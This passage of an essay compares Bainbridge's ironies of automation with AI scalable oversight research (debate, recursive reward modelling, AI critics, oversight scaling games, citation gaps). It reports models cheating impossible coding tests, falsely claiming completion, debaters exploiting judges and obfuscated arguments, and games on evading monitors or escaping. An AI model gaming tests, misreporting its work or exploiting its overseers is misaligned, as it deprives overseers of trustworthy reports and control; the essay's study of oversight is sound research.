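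Bowkis and colleagues' argument is mostly a prediction. They report that on impossible coding tasks Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and that GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29 percent of cases. These faults are serious, but researchers caught them, and Bowkis and colleagues agree that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch. The errors they fear most would go undetected, so they would not appear in figures like these.

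In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) cite both Bainbridge and the scalable oversight literature. They think the volume of AI-written work threatens to overwhelm reviewers long before any of it is too difficult for an expert. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

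They also studied code changes in the public projects of 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the number of comments that human reviewers wrote per thousand lines fell to 36 percent of its former level for changes that showed signs of AI use, and to 46 percent for the others. Over the same period, the typical regular contributor's output of code rose by 183 percent. If reviewers wrote as many comments as before on nearly three times as much code, the rate would fall to about 35 percent of its former level. The decline therefore fits Bodkin and colleagues' point about volume better than the idea that reviewers have become careless.

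Their proposal is an oral examination. Independent auditors would choose a piece of an AI company's research, and the people responsible for it would have to explain its design, behaviour and results without help from AI. If they couldn't, the company would have to stop any release that depended on the work until they could. A fairly small number of audits would detect a widespread problem. If a share r of the company's projects would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is

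1 − (1 − r)^n.

If a quarter of projects would fail an audit, 17 audits give a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure, but it takes 90 if only one in twenty would fail. Nobody has tried the audits yet. They should work well for finding lost skill and unread code, which are Bainbridge's problems, but less well for finding errors that training has shaped to look right, because a team could explain such an error fluently and the auditors might agree. The rules also don't require teams to explain why a model behaves as it does, since nobody can yet do that reliably.

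### Where Raji and Dobbe put automation research

One way to test the comparison is to look at how people who knew both literatures tried to fit them together. Raji and Dobbe took three of the problems in Amodei and colleagues' 2016 paper and looked for a real failure that matched each one. They thought the paper paid too little attention to organisations and users, so they had good reason to bring in human factors research where it fitted.

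Under safe exploration, Raji and Dobbe discuss the Tesla and Uber crashes and cite Parasuraman and Riley's work on misuse to explain why drivers rely too much on automation. For scalable oversight they chose a case with no tired or deskilled overseer, an IBM Watson system for recommending cancer treatments, on which the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston had spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law kept the developers from using patient records, so they relied on official guidelines and published studies, and the system's advice was often too general to help in the clinic. Raji and Dobbe treat this as a problem of proxies, in which developers can't train directly on what they care about and use a substitute.

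Raji and Dobbe's choice follows the 2016 paper, in which the part that most resembles a control room is not the one called "scalable oversight". But theirs is one short workshop paper that cites nothing later than 2020, so they were not responding to the 2022 definition, which is much closer to Bainbridge's impossible task. They also drew on research about trust and attention, and someone who started from Bainbridge's argument about competence might have sorted the cases differently.

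### What "anticipated" can mean

If "anticipated" means that a careful reader could have worked out today's problem from Bainbridge's paper, she did not anticipate it. The computer in her control room doesn't learn, so nothing the operators approve or overlook will change it, and reasoning about it would not lead to policy B. Norbert Wiener came closer in 1960, because the checkers program he discussed did learn, and he saw that a machine might pursue a purpose its owners didn't really want. But that program learned from the record of games, and it could not win by making a losing position look good. Neither Bainbridge nor Wiener considered a machine that learns from the verdicts of a judge less able than itself.

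"Anticipated" can also mean that Bainbridge described the overseer's position well enough for her claims to hold in a setting she had never seen, and in that sense she anticipated a good deal. Someone who took her paper seriously in 2016 would have expected human judges to approve work they couldn't assess and to fall behind any system that acted faster than they could think. That reader would also have asked whether the judges would lose their skill after a few years of letting the machine do the work, a question missing from the early papers on scalable oversight. But the reader would probably also have expected the judges' blind spots to do the same amount of harm each year, which is wrong for a system that learns from those judges.

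## Do the two fields propose the same remedies?

More than half of Bainbridge's 1983 paper is about remedies. She thought the right remedy depended on how quickly a plant can fail, how often it fails and what a shutdown costs, and she found drawbacks in nearly all the remedies she discussed.

### Bainbridge's remedies

When an operator must notice a rare event quickly, Bainbridge recommends alarms, and if necessary "alarms on alarms". A large plant also needs some automatic analysis of the alarms, because a panel full of flashing red lights only confuses people. She wants controllers to report unusual movements in the readings, to keep them from masking a fault until it fails. She also considers displays that show what each reading should be. But she points out that a computer that has the right values could do the monitoring itself, and the operator still couldn't tell whether the computer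 was right. Her partial answer, taken from Jervis and Pope (1977), is to wire the main readings directly to the control panel so that they don't depend on the computer's displays.

Bainbridge's remedy for the "impossible task" requires more of the designer. If an operator must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to use methods and criteria the operator can follow, and decide at a rate the operator can keep up with. Otherwise an operator who disagrees with a decision can't trace it back to the point where the disagreement starts. She accepts that such a computer may be less efficient.

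To maintain operators' skills, Bainbridge suggests that they control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. If this suggestion is "laughable", she writes, they need to practise on a simulator. A primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of the process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. She warns against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

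### Dividing the work

Designers of the time often assigned people and machines the tasks each did best, using a "Fitts list", named after Paul Fitts, who studied pilots' errors. Bainbridge thought this approach was no longer enough because it ignored how the two would work together and how the person would stay skilled and motivated.

In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) separated four functions that designers can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Their ten-point scale for decisions runs from the computer offering no help to the computer deciding everything and ignoring the person. They advised designers to consider first the effects on workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill, then the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision.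 Where the risks are high, they favoured only moderate automation of decisions. Onnasch's later meta-analysis supports this advice, since performance after a failure suffered most when machines went from informing people to choosing for them.

Adaptive automation changes how tasks are divided between the person and the computer from moment to moment. In an early experiment that Bainbridge describes, Chu and Rouse (1979) had a computer take over decisions when one other task was waiting if the operator was steering by hand, or three if an autopilot was steering. In principle, people get help when they are overloaded and practice when they aren't. But the computer has to measure workload as it changes, and the person has to know which tasks the computer is doing. People may also want the opposite arrangement. Bainbridge quotes Sinaiko's observation that operators let a computer do most of the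 assigning when loads were light and often overrode it when loads were heavy.

Lee and See (2004) argued in *Trust in Automation* that designers should aim for trust that matches what the system can do, not simply for more trust. Their recommendations included showing people the system's past performance and intermediate results, and simplifying its operation to make it easier to understand. This resembles Bainbridge's proposal for a computer that an operator can follow. Appropriate trust is harder to achieve with a language model that is excellent at one task and poor at a similar one, because no single level of trust is right for both.

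### A criticism from within the field

In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) apply Bainbridge's method to her own discipline. They argue that its standard solutions (training, procedures, design and automation) treat people as unreliable machine parts, and can therefore worsen the problems they are meant to solve. Procedures describe work as someone imagined it, which always differs from how people do it. In non-standard situations, breaking a rule can be safer than following it.

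The criticism also applies to better design, because designers too work from an imagined version of the job. When hospitals introduced new equipment for monitoring patients during heart surgery, staff had to do an elaborate set-up before every operation to get a usable display, which they came to call the "normal" screen. Hollnagel and Dekker conclude that systems work largely because people vary what they do to make up for gaps between the imagined job and the real one, and that designers who try to remove this variation make the gaps harder to fill.

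The paper's examples show that standard solutions can fail, but not how often, and it has no data comparing places that use them with places that don't. Practising familiar emergencies still helps a pilot in an unfamiliar one. The paper's objection to the "substitution principle" is more useful here. The principle is that a designer can replace one part of a job with a machine and leave the rest unchanged. Anyone who gives a human judge an AI assistant risks making the same mistake, because the assistant may change how the judge thinks.

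### AI critics, recursive reward modelling and debate

AI researchers have focused instead on how a person could get reliable verdicts with help from systems that may themselves be unreliable.

The simplest method is an AI critic, a model that points out flaws in another model's output. A person then decides whether the objections are sound. This relies on flaws being easier to confirm than to find. But a critic can overlook flaws or invent them, and the person still has to recognize both kinds of error.

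In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed repeating this kind of help in stages, which they called recursive reward modelling. Developers train an AI system on a task that people can judge unaided. That system helps people judge a harder task, and their judgments train a second system, which helps them judge a third task, and so on. For example, people would be slow to judge thousands of AI-written fantasy novels. Assistants could summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop, and people can judge whether the assistants do each of those jobs well.

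Leike and colleagues' proposal assumes that evaluating a result is often easier than producing it. For example, a computer may take extremely long to find a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once, but anyone can quickly check a proposed route. The same point counts against Bainbridge's argument from competence. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail for yes-or-no questions, where judging an answer may be as hard as giving it, unless the system also has to explain its answer.

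In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a large change to a computer program. One debater, the coder, writes the change, and the other, the reviewer, looks for faults. The reviewer claims that a function returns a wrong value, the coder traces through it step by step, and the reviewer disputes one step. Eventually they disagree only about which version of a software library is installed. A person can check that in a moment without reading the rest.

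If a debater splits each disputed claim into k parts and the opponent picks one to dispute, then after d rounds the judge has to check only one piece out of

k^d.

If each round splits the argument into ten parts, six rounds narrow a million steps to one. But this works only if the honest debater knows which part to pick. A dishonest debater can split an easy claim into parts so difficult that nobody can find the false one, even though both sides know it exists. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it has occurred in experiments.

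In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' solution, the second debater estimates how likely each part of the argument is to be true. The first debater must then show where an estimate is wrong, and loses if it can't. This makes obfuscation pointless, but it also defeats some correct arguments. If a conclusion needs 100 independent steps and the estimator gives each a 99 percent chance of being right, the chance that every step is right is only about 37 percent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win if small changes in such estimates don't decide the outcome. When small changes do decide it, the method errs on the side of rejecting the argument.

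### Systems that people can follow

Researchers in both fields are willing to sacrifice efficiency so that a person can follow what a machine is doing. An earlier form of debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in 2024, is especially close to Bainbridge's suggestion because the debaters must write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. For a large program, that would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works.

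The newer forms of debate save the judge effort by showing only a small part of the argument, so the judge can reach the right verdict on a program without understanding it. That may be enough for training, where developers need only a verdict, but an operator who may have to take over needs to understand the program.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) draws on human factors research to distinguish three possible aims of human oversight: taking over when the AI system fails, detecting its errors, and having the human and the AI perform better together than either could alone. Debate and critics mainly help detect errors. The hands-on practice that Bainbridge proposes prepares people to take over, and none of the three AI methods has an equivalent.

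*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) suggests a practical way to connect the two fields. Mathematical work on debate usually assumes that the human judgments it relies on are correct. This paper allows for human errors in carrying out checks, and its guarantees depend on how often those errors occur. Human factors researchers have spent decades measuring such error rates.

### Does an AI assistant make people better judges?

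Bowman and colleagues' 2022 experiment is now mainly of historical interest because its chatbot was far weaker than current models. It used a design called sandwiching, in which the model is better at a task than typical people but worse than experts. Participants answered 100 multiple-choice questions from a test called MMLU with the chatbot's help and another 100 without it. People alone scored 57.2 percent, the model alone scored 65.6 percent using the best of several methods, and people with the chatbot scored 75.4 percent. In a reading test that allowed five minutes for a 5,000-word story, the corresponding figures were 48.6, 66.9 and 76.8 percent.

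These averages come from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person from each group for being better than the model (on MMLU, this person scored 84 percent alone). This followed the sandwiching design, but it also removed the people the chatbot was least likely to help. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the chatbot worked. Someone supervising a model on an unsolved problem would not have this feedback. However, participants' accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7 percent between the first and second halves of the assisted work.

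Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* (2025) and found a less encouraging explanation for the MMLU result. People who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot about a question were less likely to get it right. Participants may have succeeded by simply answering the questions they knew and accepting the chatbot's answers to the rest.

A rough calculation shows how well that rule could work. Suppose people know the answers to a share k of the questions and guess among four options on the rest. Then

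k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.572,

so k is about 0.43. When asked directly, the chatbot was right 57.2 percent of the time, the same as the unassisted people. If people accept its answer whenever they don't know their own, they score

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 = 0.756.

That is almost exactly the observed 75.4 percent. The calculation makes the generous assumption that the chatbot does no worse on questions that people can't answer, but it doesn't assume that people have any skill at cross-examination. For the reading test, the same calculation gives 72 percent, while people scored 76.8 percent. Participants in that test could ask for a quotation and look it up in the story, so they may have been checking the chatbot's answers.

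The rule will help less as models improve, because people will know fewer answers that the model doesn't. In their own experiments, Recchia and colleagues told participants that the model was right most of the time but not always. Showing them arguments for both answers produced no overall gain, though it helped when the model was wrong. In a second experiment, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even the wrong ones.

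Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, suggests that such disappointments are common. As Recchia and colleagues summarise it, the analysis covered 106 experiments published from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Working together tended to make decisions worse and improve results on creating content. The studies from 2022 and 2023 alone did not show the overall loss, so it may not hold for newer systems.

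### Sending people the right cases

Jain and colleagues used this pattern in their experiment with 1,918 sentences from a chatbot's answers. The AI system was right 87.7 percent of the time overall, but only 60.5 percent of the time on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62 percent or less. A majority vote of human raters was right on 71.3 percent of those 280, so Jain and colleagues used the human verdicts for them and the AI's for the rest.

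If s is the share of cases that go to people, and h and a are the accuracy of the people and the AI on those cases, the gain is

s × (h − a).

Here the gain is 0.146 × 10.8, or about 1.6 percentage points, which brings the total to 89.3 percent. The gain depends on finding cases where people do better than the AI, so the AI's confidence has to be a good guide to its accuracy. Jain and colleagues chose the cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure the result, so the result may be slightly too high.

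They then tried to improve h by giving raters different parts of the AI's work. Search results with selected quotations raised individual accuracy on the difficult sentences from 67.3 to 73.3 percent. This evidence helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no detectable harm when the verdict was wrong. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts, they did even better when the AI was right but significantly worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong. Showing a verdict with a confidence score also led to over-reliance, which persisted even when raters were paid a bonus for accuracy.

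When raters saw only the evidence and their answers were combined by majority vote, they scored 84.5 percent on the difficult sentences, which brought the overall score to 91.3 percent. Some of these raters had taken part in earlier rounds, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

In a later round with the same pool of raters, unassisted individuals scored 74.1 percent on the difficult sentences, about the same as the earlier group had scored with the best assistance. Evidence no longer helped them significantly, and showing them everything, including verdicts and confidence, reduced their accuracy to 70.0 percent. Less able raters may have dropped out, but the result fits Bainbridge's belief in the value of practice. This change between rounds also makes a single experiment a poor basis for choosing an assistant that people will use for years.

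### Debate with human judges

Jain and colleagues also showed some raters two AI-written arguments, one for each verdict. These raters did not over-rely on the AI, but they were no more accurate than unassisted raters, perhaps because they ignored much of the text. The model had not been trained to argue both sides, so this was a weak test of debate.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a fuller test in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asking 507 people across five experiments about unfamiliar developments in science and technology, such as "mirror life". About half began with a false general belief about the topic. People were right 41.3 percent of the time before reading a three-round debate between two copies of an AI model, and 57.6 percent afterward. People who instead questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer in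 some sessions and the wrong one in others, went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

The improvement after debate is unlikely to be due to chance, but the comparison with the single adviser is less certain. The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve. The two groups finished about nine points apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance with roughly a hundred people in each. A score of 57.6 percent is not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. Confidence-weighted votes among several judges scored 65.3 percent. Even when Carro and colleagues kept only the most confident quarter or so of judgments, one in four of those was wrong.

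*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had earlier compared debate with a single adviser for claims about COVID-19, and its results also favoured debate. But its adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, which made it a weak baseline. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) therefore uses a comparison in which the adviser is not forced to argue for wrong answers. This is closer to ordinary use, where a person usually consults one model, which normally gives the answer it considers best.

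Carro and colleagues mention two recent studies of what happens when debaters learn from the judge's verdicts during training. Wells and colleagues found that training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical accuracy, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues found less exploitation of the reward than with a standard method. Both results can be true, since debate may reduce exploitation without removing it.

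### Who checks the checker?

When one machine helps to check another, someone has to know whether the helper is reliable. Bainbridge raised this problem about alarms, and it recurs at every stage of recursive reward modelling. Leike and colleagues say that the user does a smaller part of the evaluation at each successive stage. They leave open whether one assistant's mistakes cause larger ones in the next system, or whether developers can arrange the training so that mistakes shrink.

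Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to put numbers on this. They had AI models play games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or control a "Houdini", and rated the players as in chess. With ratings G and H, the Guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

A Guard rated 400 points lower wins about 9 percent of the time. Engels and colleagues calculated whether a trusted model could do better by overseeing a slightly stronger one, which would oversee an even stronger one. Every stage has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage.

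Suppose a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability, but must oversee one that is 800 points more able. Overseeing it in one step has a 9 percent chance of success. Splitting the gap into four steps of 200 points gives a 76 percent chance at each step and 33 percent overall. With eight steps of 100 points, the overall chance falls to 27 percent. Adding steps helps up to a point, but can't make this game safe.

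With a gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated success rates for oversight in the four games studied were 51.7 percent for debate, 13.5 percent for Mafia (a party game about finding a hidden traitor), 10.0 percent for finding malicious code and 9.4 percent for stopping a simulated escape. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that debate had the highest rate. But a judge who guesses would be right half the time in a debate and almost never in the other games, so 51.7 percent is close to no oversight at all. The games were simple and the models deceived because they were instructed to, so these rates are not estimates of how often real oversight would fail.

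Engineers deal with unreliable alarms partly by making them independent, as with the readings Bainbridge wanted wired directly to the control panel. AI checkers are harder to make independent if they are copies of one model. Carro and colleagues formed panels of AI judges and let them discuss their verdicts. In three-judge panels made from a single model, minority judges who were right gave up their answer 25.8 percent of the time, while those who were wrong did so 17.7 percent of the time. When the panels mixed different models, minority judges gave up wrong answers more often than correct ones, a change that could be due to chance with three judges but was clearer with seven.

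Gaube and colleagues also recommend several layers of oversight, but with people at each. A radiologist might correct individual AI reports, developers might watch for a decline in performance over weeks, and a compliance officer might order the hospital to retrain the system. This doesn't end the regress, but the people in the later layers look at different information and have more time.

Bainbridge proposed one further remedy, for failures that happen too fast for any operator to respond. If engineers can't provide a reliable automatic response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, the process should not be built.

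## How often do the two literatures cite each other?

The papers that defined scalable oversight almost never cite human factors research on automation. Some discuss problems that this research had already measured, such as people trusting a machine's output too much, but describe these problems as if nobody had studied them.

### What the reference lists show

The lists below come from seven papers published between 2016 and 2025. Two of them are about AI critics. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes language models trained to point out flaws in summaries, and *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained to do the same for code. Another paper, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019), calls for experiments on whether people are good enough judges for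 debate to work.

"Human factors research" in the table means studies of how people monitor, trust or take over from automated systems. More general work on how people use computers and AI models belongs to the neighbouring field of human-computer interaction (HCI) and goes in the last column.

| Paper | Works listed | Human factors research on automation | Closest other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | 170 | None | Two papers on automatic control from *Automatica*, Bainbridge's journal |
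| Leike and colleagues, 2018 | About 180 | None | Norbert Wiener's 1960 article on automation |
| Irving and Askell, 2019 | 58 | None | A 1983 paper on testing software with a person playing the computer |
| Bowman and colleagues, 2022 | 31 | None | Five works on people making decisions with AI |
| Saunders and colleagues, 2022 | About 60 | None | A study of people checking facts with AI-written briefs |
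| McAleese and colleagues, 2024 | 31 | None | A study of how securely people program with an AI assistant |
| Jain and colleagues, 2025 | About 60 | Parasuraman and Riley (1997); Lee and See (2004) | Many HCI studies |

The seven lists have nearly 600 entries in total, counting a work each time it appears. Two of those entries are human factors research on automation, and neither is Bainbridge's paper.

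Seven papers can't give a rate for the whole field. If half of all papers on scalable oversight cited automation research, a random seven would include no more than one such paper about 6 percent of the time, so a rate that high looks unlikely. But these seven are prominent papers, not a random sample, and they aren't independent of each other. Each of the six that cite no automation research has at least one of Jan Leike, Dario Amodei and Amanda Askell as an author. The reference lists are therefore better evidence of what a small group of people had read than of the field as a whole, though this group did much to define the problem.

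### Near misses

Amodei and colleagues drew on work outside machine learning. They borrowed methods from econometrics and cited a 1984 work on British monetary policy by Charles Goodhart, who is known for observing that a measure stops being reliable once people use it as a target. They also cited two papers from the journal *Automatica* when discussing how a machine could recognise unfamiliar conditions and fall back on cautious behaviour. One surveys ways to detect changes in a signal, and the other is about designing controllers that keep a system within safe limits.

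Bainbridge's paper, published in the same journal five years before the first of these, is about what happens to the operator at that point. Amodei and colleagues come close to her subject when they suggest that a system could ask a person for information, but note that there may be no time to ask. Their conclusion also mentions machine learning systems controlling industrial processes, her main setting. Yet their survey of other communities working on safety doesn't mention human factors. It covers engineers who verify the software of physical systems, groups concerned about superintelligence, and researchers working on issues such as privacy, fairness and security.

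Leike and colleagues cited one of the oldest warnings about automation, in which Norbert Wiener said that people may be too slow to stop a machine pursuing the wrong purpose. They also cited a *Marine Corps Gazette* article on red teams (groups that attack a plan to expose its weaknesses). They did not cite the later research on the people who have to supervise automation.

The omission is most surprising in Irving and Askell, because their main argument is that AI safety researchers need to study people. They call on experimental psychology, cognitive science, economics, political science and social psychology, with neuroscience and law as adjacent fields. They cite Tversky and Kahneman on biases in judgment, Tetlock on forecasting, and a review of doctors' biases. They say their aim is closer to engineering than to science. Most social scientists want to know how people behave in ordinary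 life, whereas AI developers can train the judges, drop the poor ones and change the format of the debate until people judge well. Human factors researchers have much the same aim when they redesign a cockpit or a control room.

One of Irving and Askell's trials shows what such a researcher might have contributed. In an informal debate on a question in theoretical computer science, a lay judge sided with the liar after misunderstanding the question. The honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking and so never corrected the mistake. In the next debate, the organisers let a judge ask questions throughout. Both the problem and the remedy are familiar to people who design how operators and machines exchange information.

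Still, much of what Irving and Askell wanted to know belongs to the fields they named. Experiments on watching gauges don't show whether a judge with strong confirmation bias will reward a dishonest debater, which is a question about reasoning. Human factors research is more useful for other questions they raise, such as whether training makes people better judges and whether teams do better than individuals.

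Bowman and colleagues cite research on people working with AI, and single out a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues. It found that simple explanations from an AI system tend to make people trust it more than they should, and that teams do worse when the AI gives its answer before the person has tried the problem. Both findings are relevant to automation bias. Bowman and colleagues cite none of the classic work on automation, though they do cite a psychology paper older than Bainbridge's, published in 1980, on training people to judge how confident they should be.

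Saunders and colleagues come closest to describing automation bias, though they don't use the term. They list as a limitation that the people they hired may have judged answers wrongly by "trusting the model summaries too much". Their first suggestions for future research are to study human cognitive errors and how biased supervision might train systems to mislead their supervisors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had published experiments 23 years earlier on people following a faulty aid.

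Using a method from the automation literature might have changed what Saunders and colleagues could find, though a citation alone would not have. Bahner and colleagues had recorded which readings people opened before accepting an aid's diagnosis. The equivalent for a summary would be to record which passages of the source a person reread before approving it. This would help separate people who trusted the summary without checking from people who checked and still missed the mistake. Saunders and colleagues mention both groups but could not tell them apart.

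McAleese and colleagues also worry that AI critics may remove some human biases and introduce new ones. Consistent new biases could make training worse even when people catch more bugs. Human factors researchers have long studied how an aid changes its user's errors, but AI safety researchers added the concern about training.

Engels and colleagues, who calculated how well weaker AI systems could oversee stronger ones, cite a safety report from the US Federal Aviation Administration and a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission paper on safety goals for reactors. Much of the evidence on human supervision comes from aviation and nuclear power, but Engels and colleagues don't cite any work by Endsley, Parasuraman or Sheridan, or Lee and See's review of trust. In fairness, the overseers in their experiments were AI models, which don't get bored or lose their skills through disuse.

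### Automation research by way of HCI

Jain and colleagues cite Lee and See for the idea that trust should match what a system can do, and Parasuraman and Riley for the harm of relying on a system too much or too little. Both works appeared in the journal *Human Factors*, but Jain and colleagues present them as part of HCI. They call amplified oversight "fundamentally an HCI problem" and describe their study as one of the first concrete opportunities for HCI and AI alignment researchers to work together.

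HCI researchers have studied trust and reliance in people who use AI for tasks such as checking facts or classifying images. These tasks are much more like rating a chatbot's answers than flying an airliner is. An AI researcher looking for how to present a model's advice will probably find this work first, but it can repeat older ideas without citing where they came from. For example, Jain and colleagues cite a 2023 study for the point that over-reliance often reflects a rational weighing of costs and benefits, but they don't cite Moray and Inagaki, who made a similar argument about complacency in 2000.

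Some AI papers cite the human factors literature directly. Raji and Dobbe used Parasuraman and Riley's work to explain two fatal car crashes. *Intelligent AI Delegation* cites Bainbridge, and Bodkin and colleagues cite both Bainbridge and work on scalable oversight. The last two papers date from 2026, by which time AI agents had made many programmers' jobs much like an operator's. Two papers are too few to establish a trend, though they may be the start of one.

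### Human factors researchers on advanced AI

In all of these citations, AI research cites human factors research. Citations in the other direction could begin only after 2016, when scalable oversight got its name, but human factors researchers have since written about advanced AI themselves.

In *Ironies of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Endsley extended Bainbridge's argument to machine-learning systems. She argued that people find such systems hard to understand, and that a system's hidden limitations and biases can distort its users' decisions. She focuses mainly on people working with a finished system, so most of her argument is about run-time oversight.

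*Managing the Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Salmon and colleagues, 2023) presents the views of ten researchers on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. The researchers broadly agreed that AGI could threaten humanity's existence and that its designers should draw on human factors. The article also reports little evidence that the discipline was influencing AGI development. Hancock's *Avoiding Adverse Autonomous Agent Actions* (2022) also discusses machines that act on their own, whereas the field had focused for decades on aids and autopilots.

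These works share AI safety's concern about where the technology is going, which is different from using its research on oversight. A writer can take the case for existential risk from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* without having heard of debate or recursive reward modelling, much as an AI researcher can cite Norbert Wiener without having heard of Bainbridge.

### Automation bias in European law

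Legislators have adopted the vocabulary of automation research more readily than many AI safety researchers have. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while the systems are in use. Providers must enable overseers to understand a system's limitations, disregard or override its output, and stop it. They must also enable overseers to stay aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias.

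Research on automation bias gives reasons to doubt that awareness of it will be enough. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that it persists despite training and instructions. The Act also requires, with exceptions, that at least two people separately confirm a match made by some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. In experiments on automation bias, two-person crews working together did no better than individuals. Two people who check separately may do better, provided they don't both defer to the same output.

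Jain and colleagues also cite Article 14, saying that effective human oversight requires people and AI to have complementary strengths. That is a reasonable view of what would make oversight worthwhile, but the Act's wording does not require a person and a machine together to outperform the machine alone. Article 14 also does not address the problem specific to training, where a model learns from the mistakes its overseers miss.

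### How to measure the gap

The closest large-scale measurement covers a different pair of fields. Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied 6,442 papers in AI safety and AI ethics, a field concerned with harms such as discrimination. They found that 83.1 percent of co-authorship ties were between people in the same field.

How striking that is depends on the relative sizes of the fields. If a share p of researchers belong to one field, the rest belong to the other, and everyone chooses co-authors at random, the expected share of ties within a field is about

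p² + (1 − p)².

If the two fields were the same size, chance alone would put 50 percent of co-authorships within a field, so 83.1 percent would indicate a strong separation. If one field had 90 percent of the researchers, chance alone would give 82 percent. Co-authorship also differs from citation, since people often cite researchers they have never met.

Nobody appears to have made a similar count for human factors and scalable oversight. One could start with a random sample of 200 papers on scalable oversight, including those that call it something else, and record how many cite at least one study of people supervising automation. If 10 percent did, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points. The sample should include blog posts, which citation databases often miss. McAleese and colleagues, for instance, cite a progress update on debate from LessWrong and a proposal for another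 oversight method from the Alignment Forum, two websites where AI safety researchers publish.

A citation rate of 10 percent would be hard to interpret without a comparison, because most pairs of fields seldom cite each other. A comparison could count how often the same 200 papers cite human-computer interaction or the psychology of judgment. If they often cite those fields but hardly ever cite automation research, as the reference lists of Irving and Askell and of Bowman and colleagues suggest, the gap would be specific to automation research rather than just a result of machine learning researchers reading little about people.

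Some papers, such as a proof about the computational power of debate, also have no reason to cite Bainbridge. Two readers who cannot see the reference lists could therefore mark the papers that make claims about how people check, trust or learn from a machine, and the researchers could calculate a separate citation rate for those. To measure citation in the opposite direction, the researchers could take human factors papers on AI published since 2016 and count citations of work on oversight separately from citations of general arguments about AI risk.

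## Why is there so little citation between them?

There are at least five possible reasons why papers on scalable oversight so rarely cite research on automation. The two fields may work on different problems. They may have developed among different people, or use different words for the same thing. AI safety researchers may doubt that findings about autopilots apply to machines more capable than people. Or they may learn of the findings through human-computer interaction (HCI) research that doesn't credit the original work. Several of these could be true at once, but each would leave different evidence, so we can check some of them against what the papers cite and what researchers say.

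### Different problems

Most human factors research on automation concerns people who operate a finished system, while early work on scalable oversight concerned the training signal. If this difference is why AI researchers overlooked the older work, citations to it should appear as they begin to study the supervision of deployed agents.

Some papers on overseeing AI cite the older research on automation. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studies AI monitors that read the record of a coding agent's work and pick out the decisions its user should check. Sun and colleagues work in machine learning, at a Chinese university and a video company, and have no obvious professional reason to know about control rooms. Yet their survey of earlier work begins with Bainbridge and with Endsley and Kiris, and they take from Endsley the idea that a supervisor needs situation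 awareness. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper on how people take part in running AI systems, also cites Bainbridge, as do Mitchell and colleagues in their paper on agents.

One would expect this if the difference in problems had kept the fields apart. But a search for recent papers that cite Bainbridge will find some, and a handful can't show that the share of such papers has risen. Citing Bainbridge may also change little about a paper's research. For example, the main experiments by Sun and colleagues measure how well eight AI models find the important decisions, but not whether people who receive the results check more carefully.

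The difference in problems doesn't explain all the older omissions either. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues noticed a problem close to automation bias, even though it arose in work on training.

### Separate origins

In 2016 Amodei and colleagues listed the other communities they knew were working on safety. Their example from engineering was the mathematical verification of the US aircraft collision avoidance system. That system tells pilots to climb or descend, so it works only if they notice and obey its instructions. Whether they do is a human factors question, but Amodei and colleagues mentioned only the proof about the software, and added that such proofs are often not feasible for modern machine learning.

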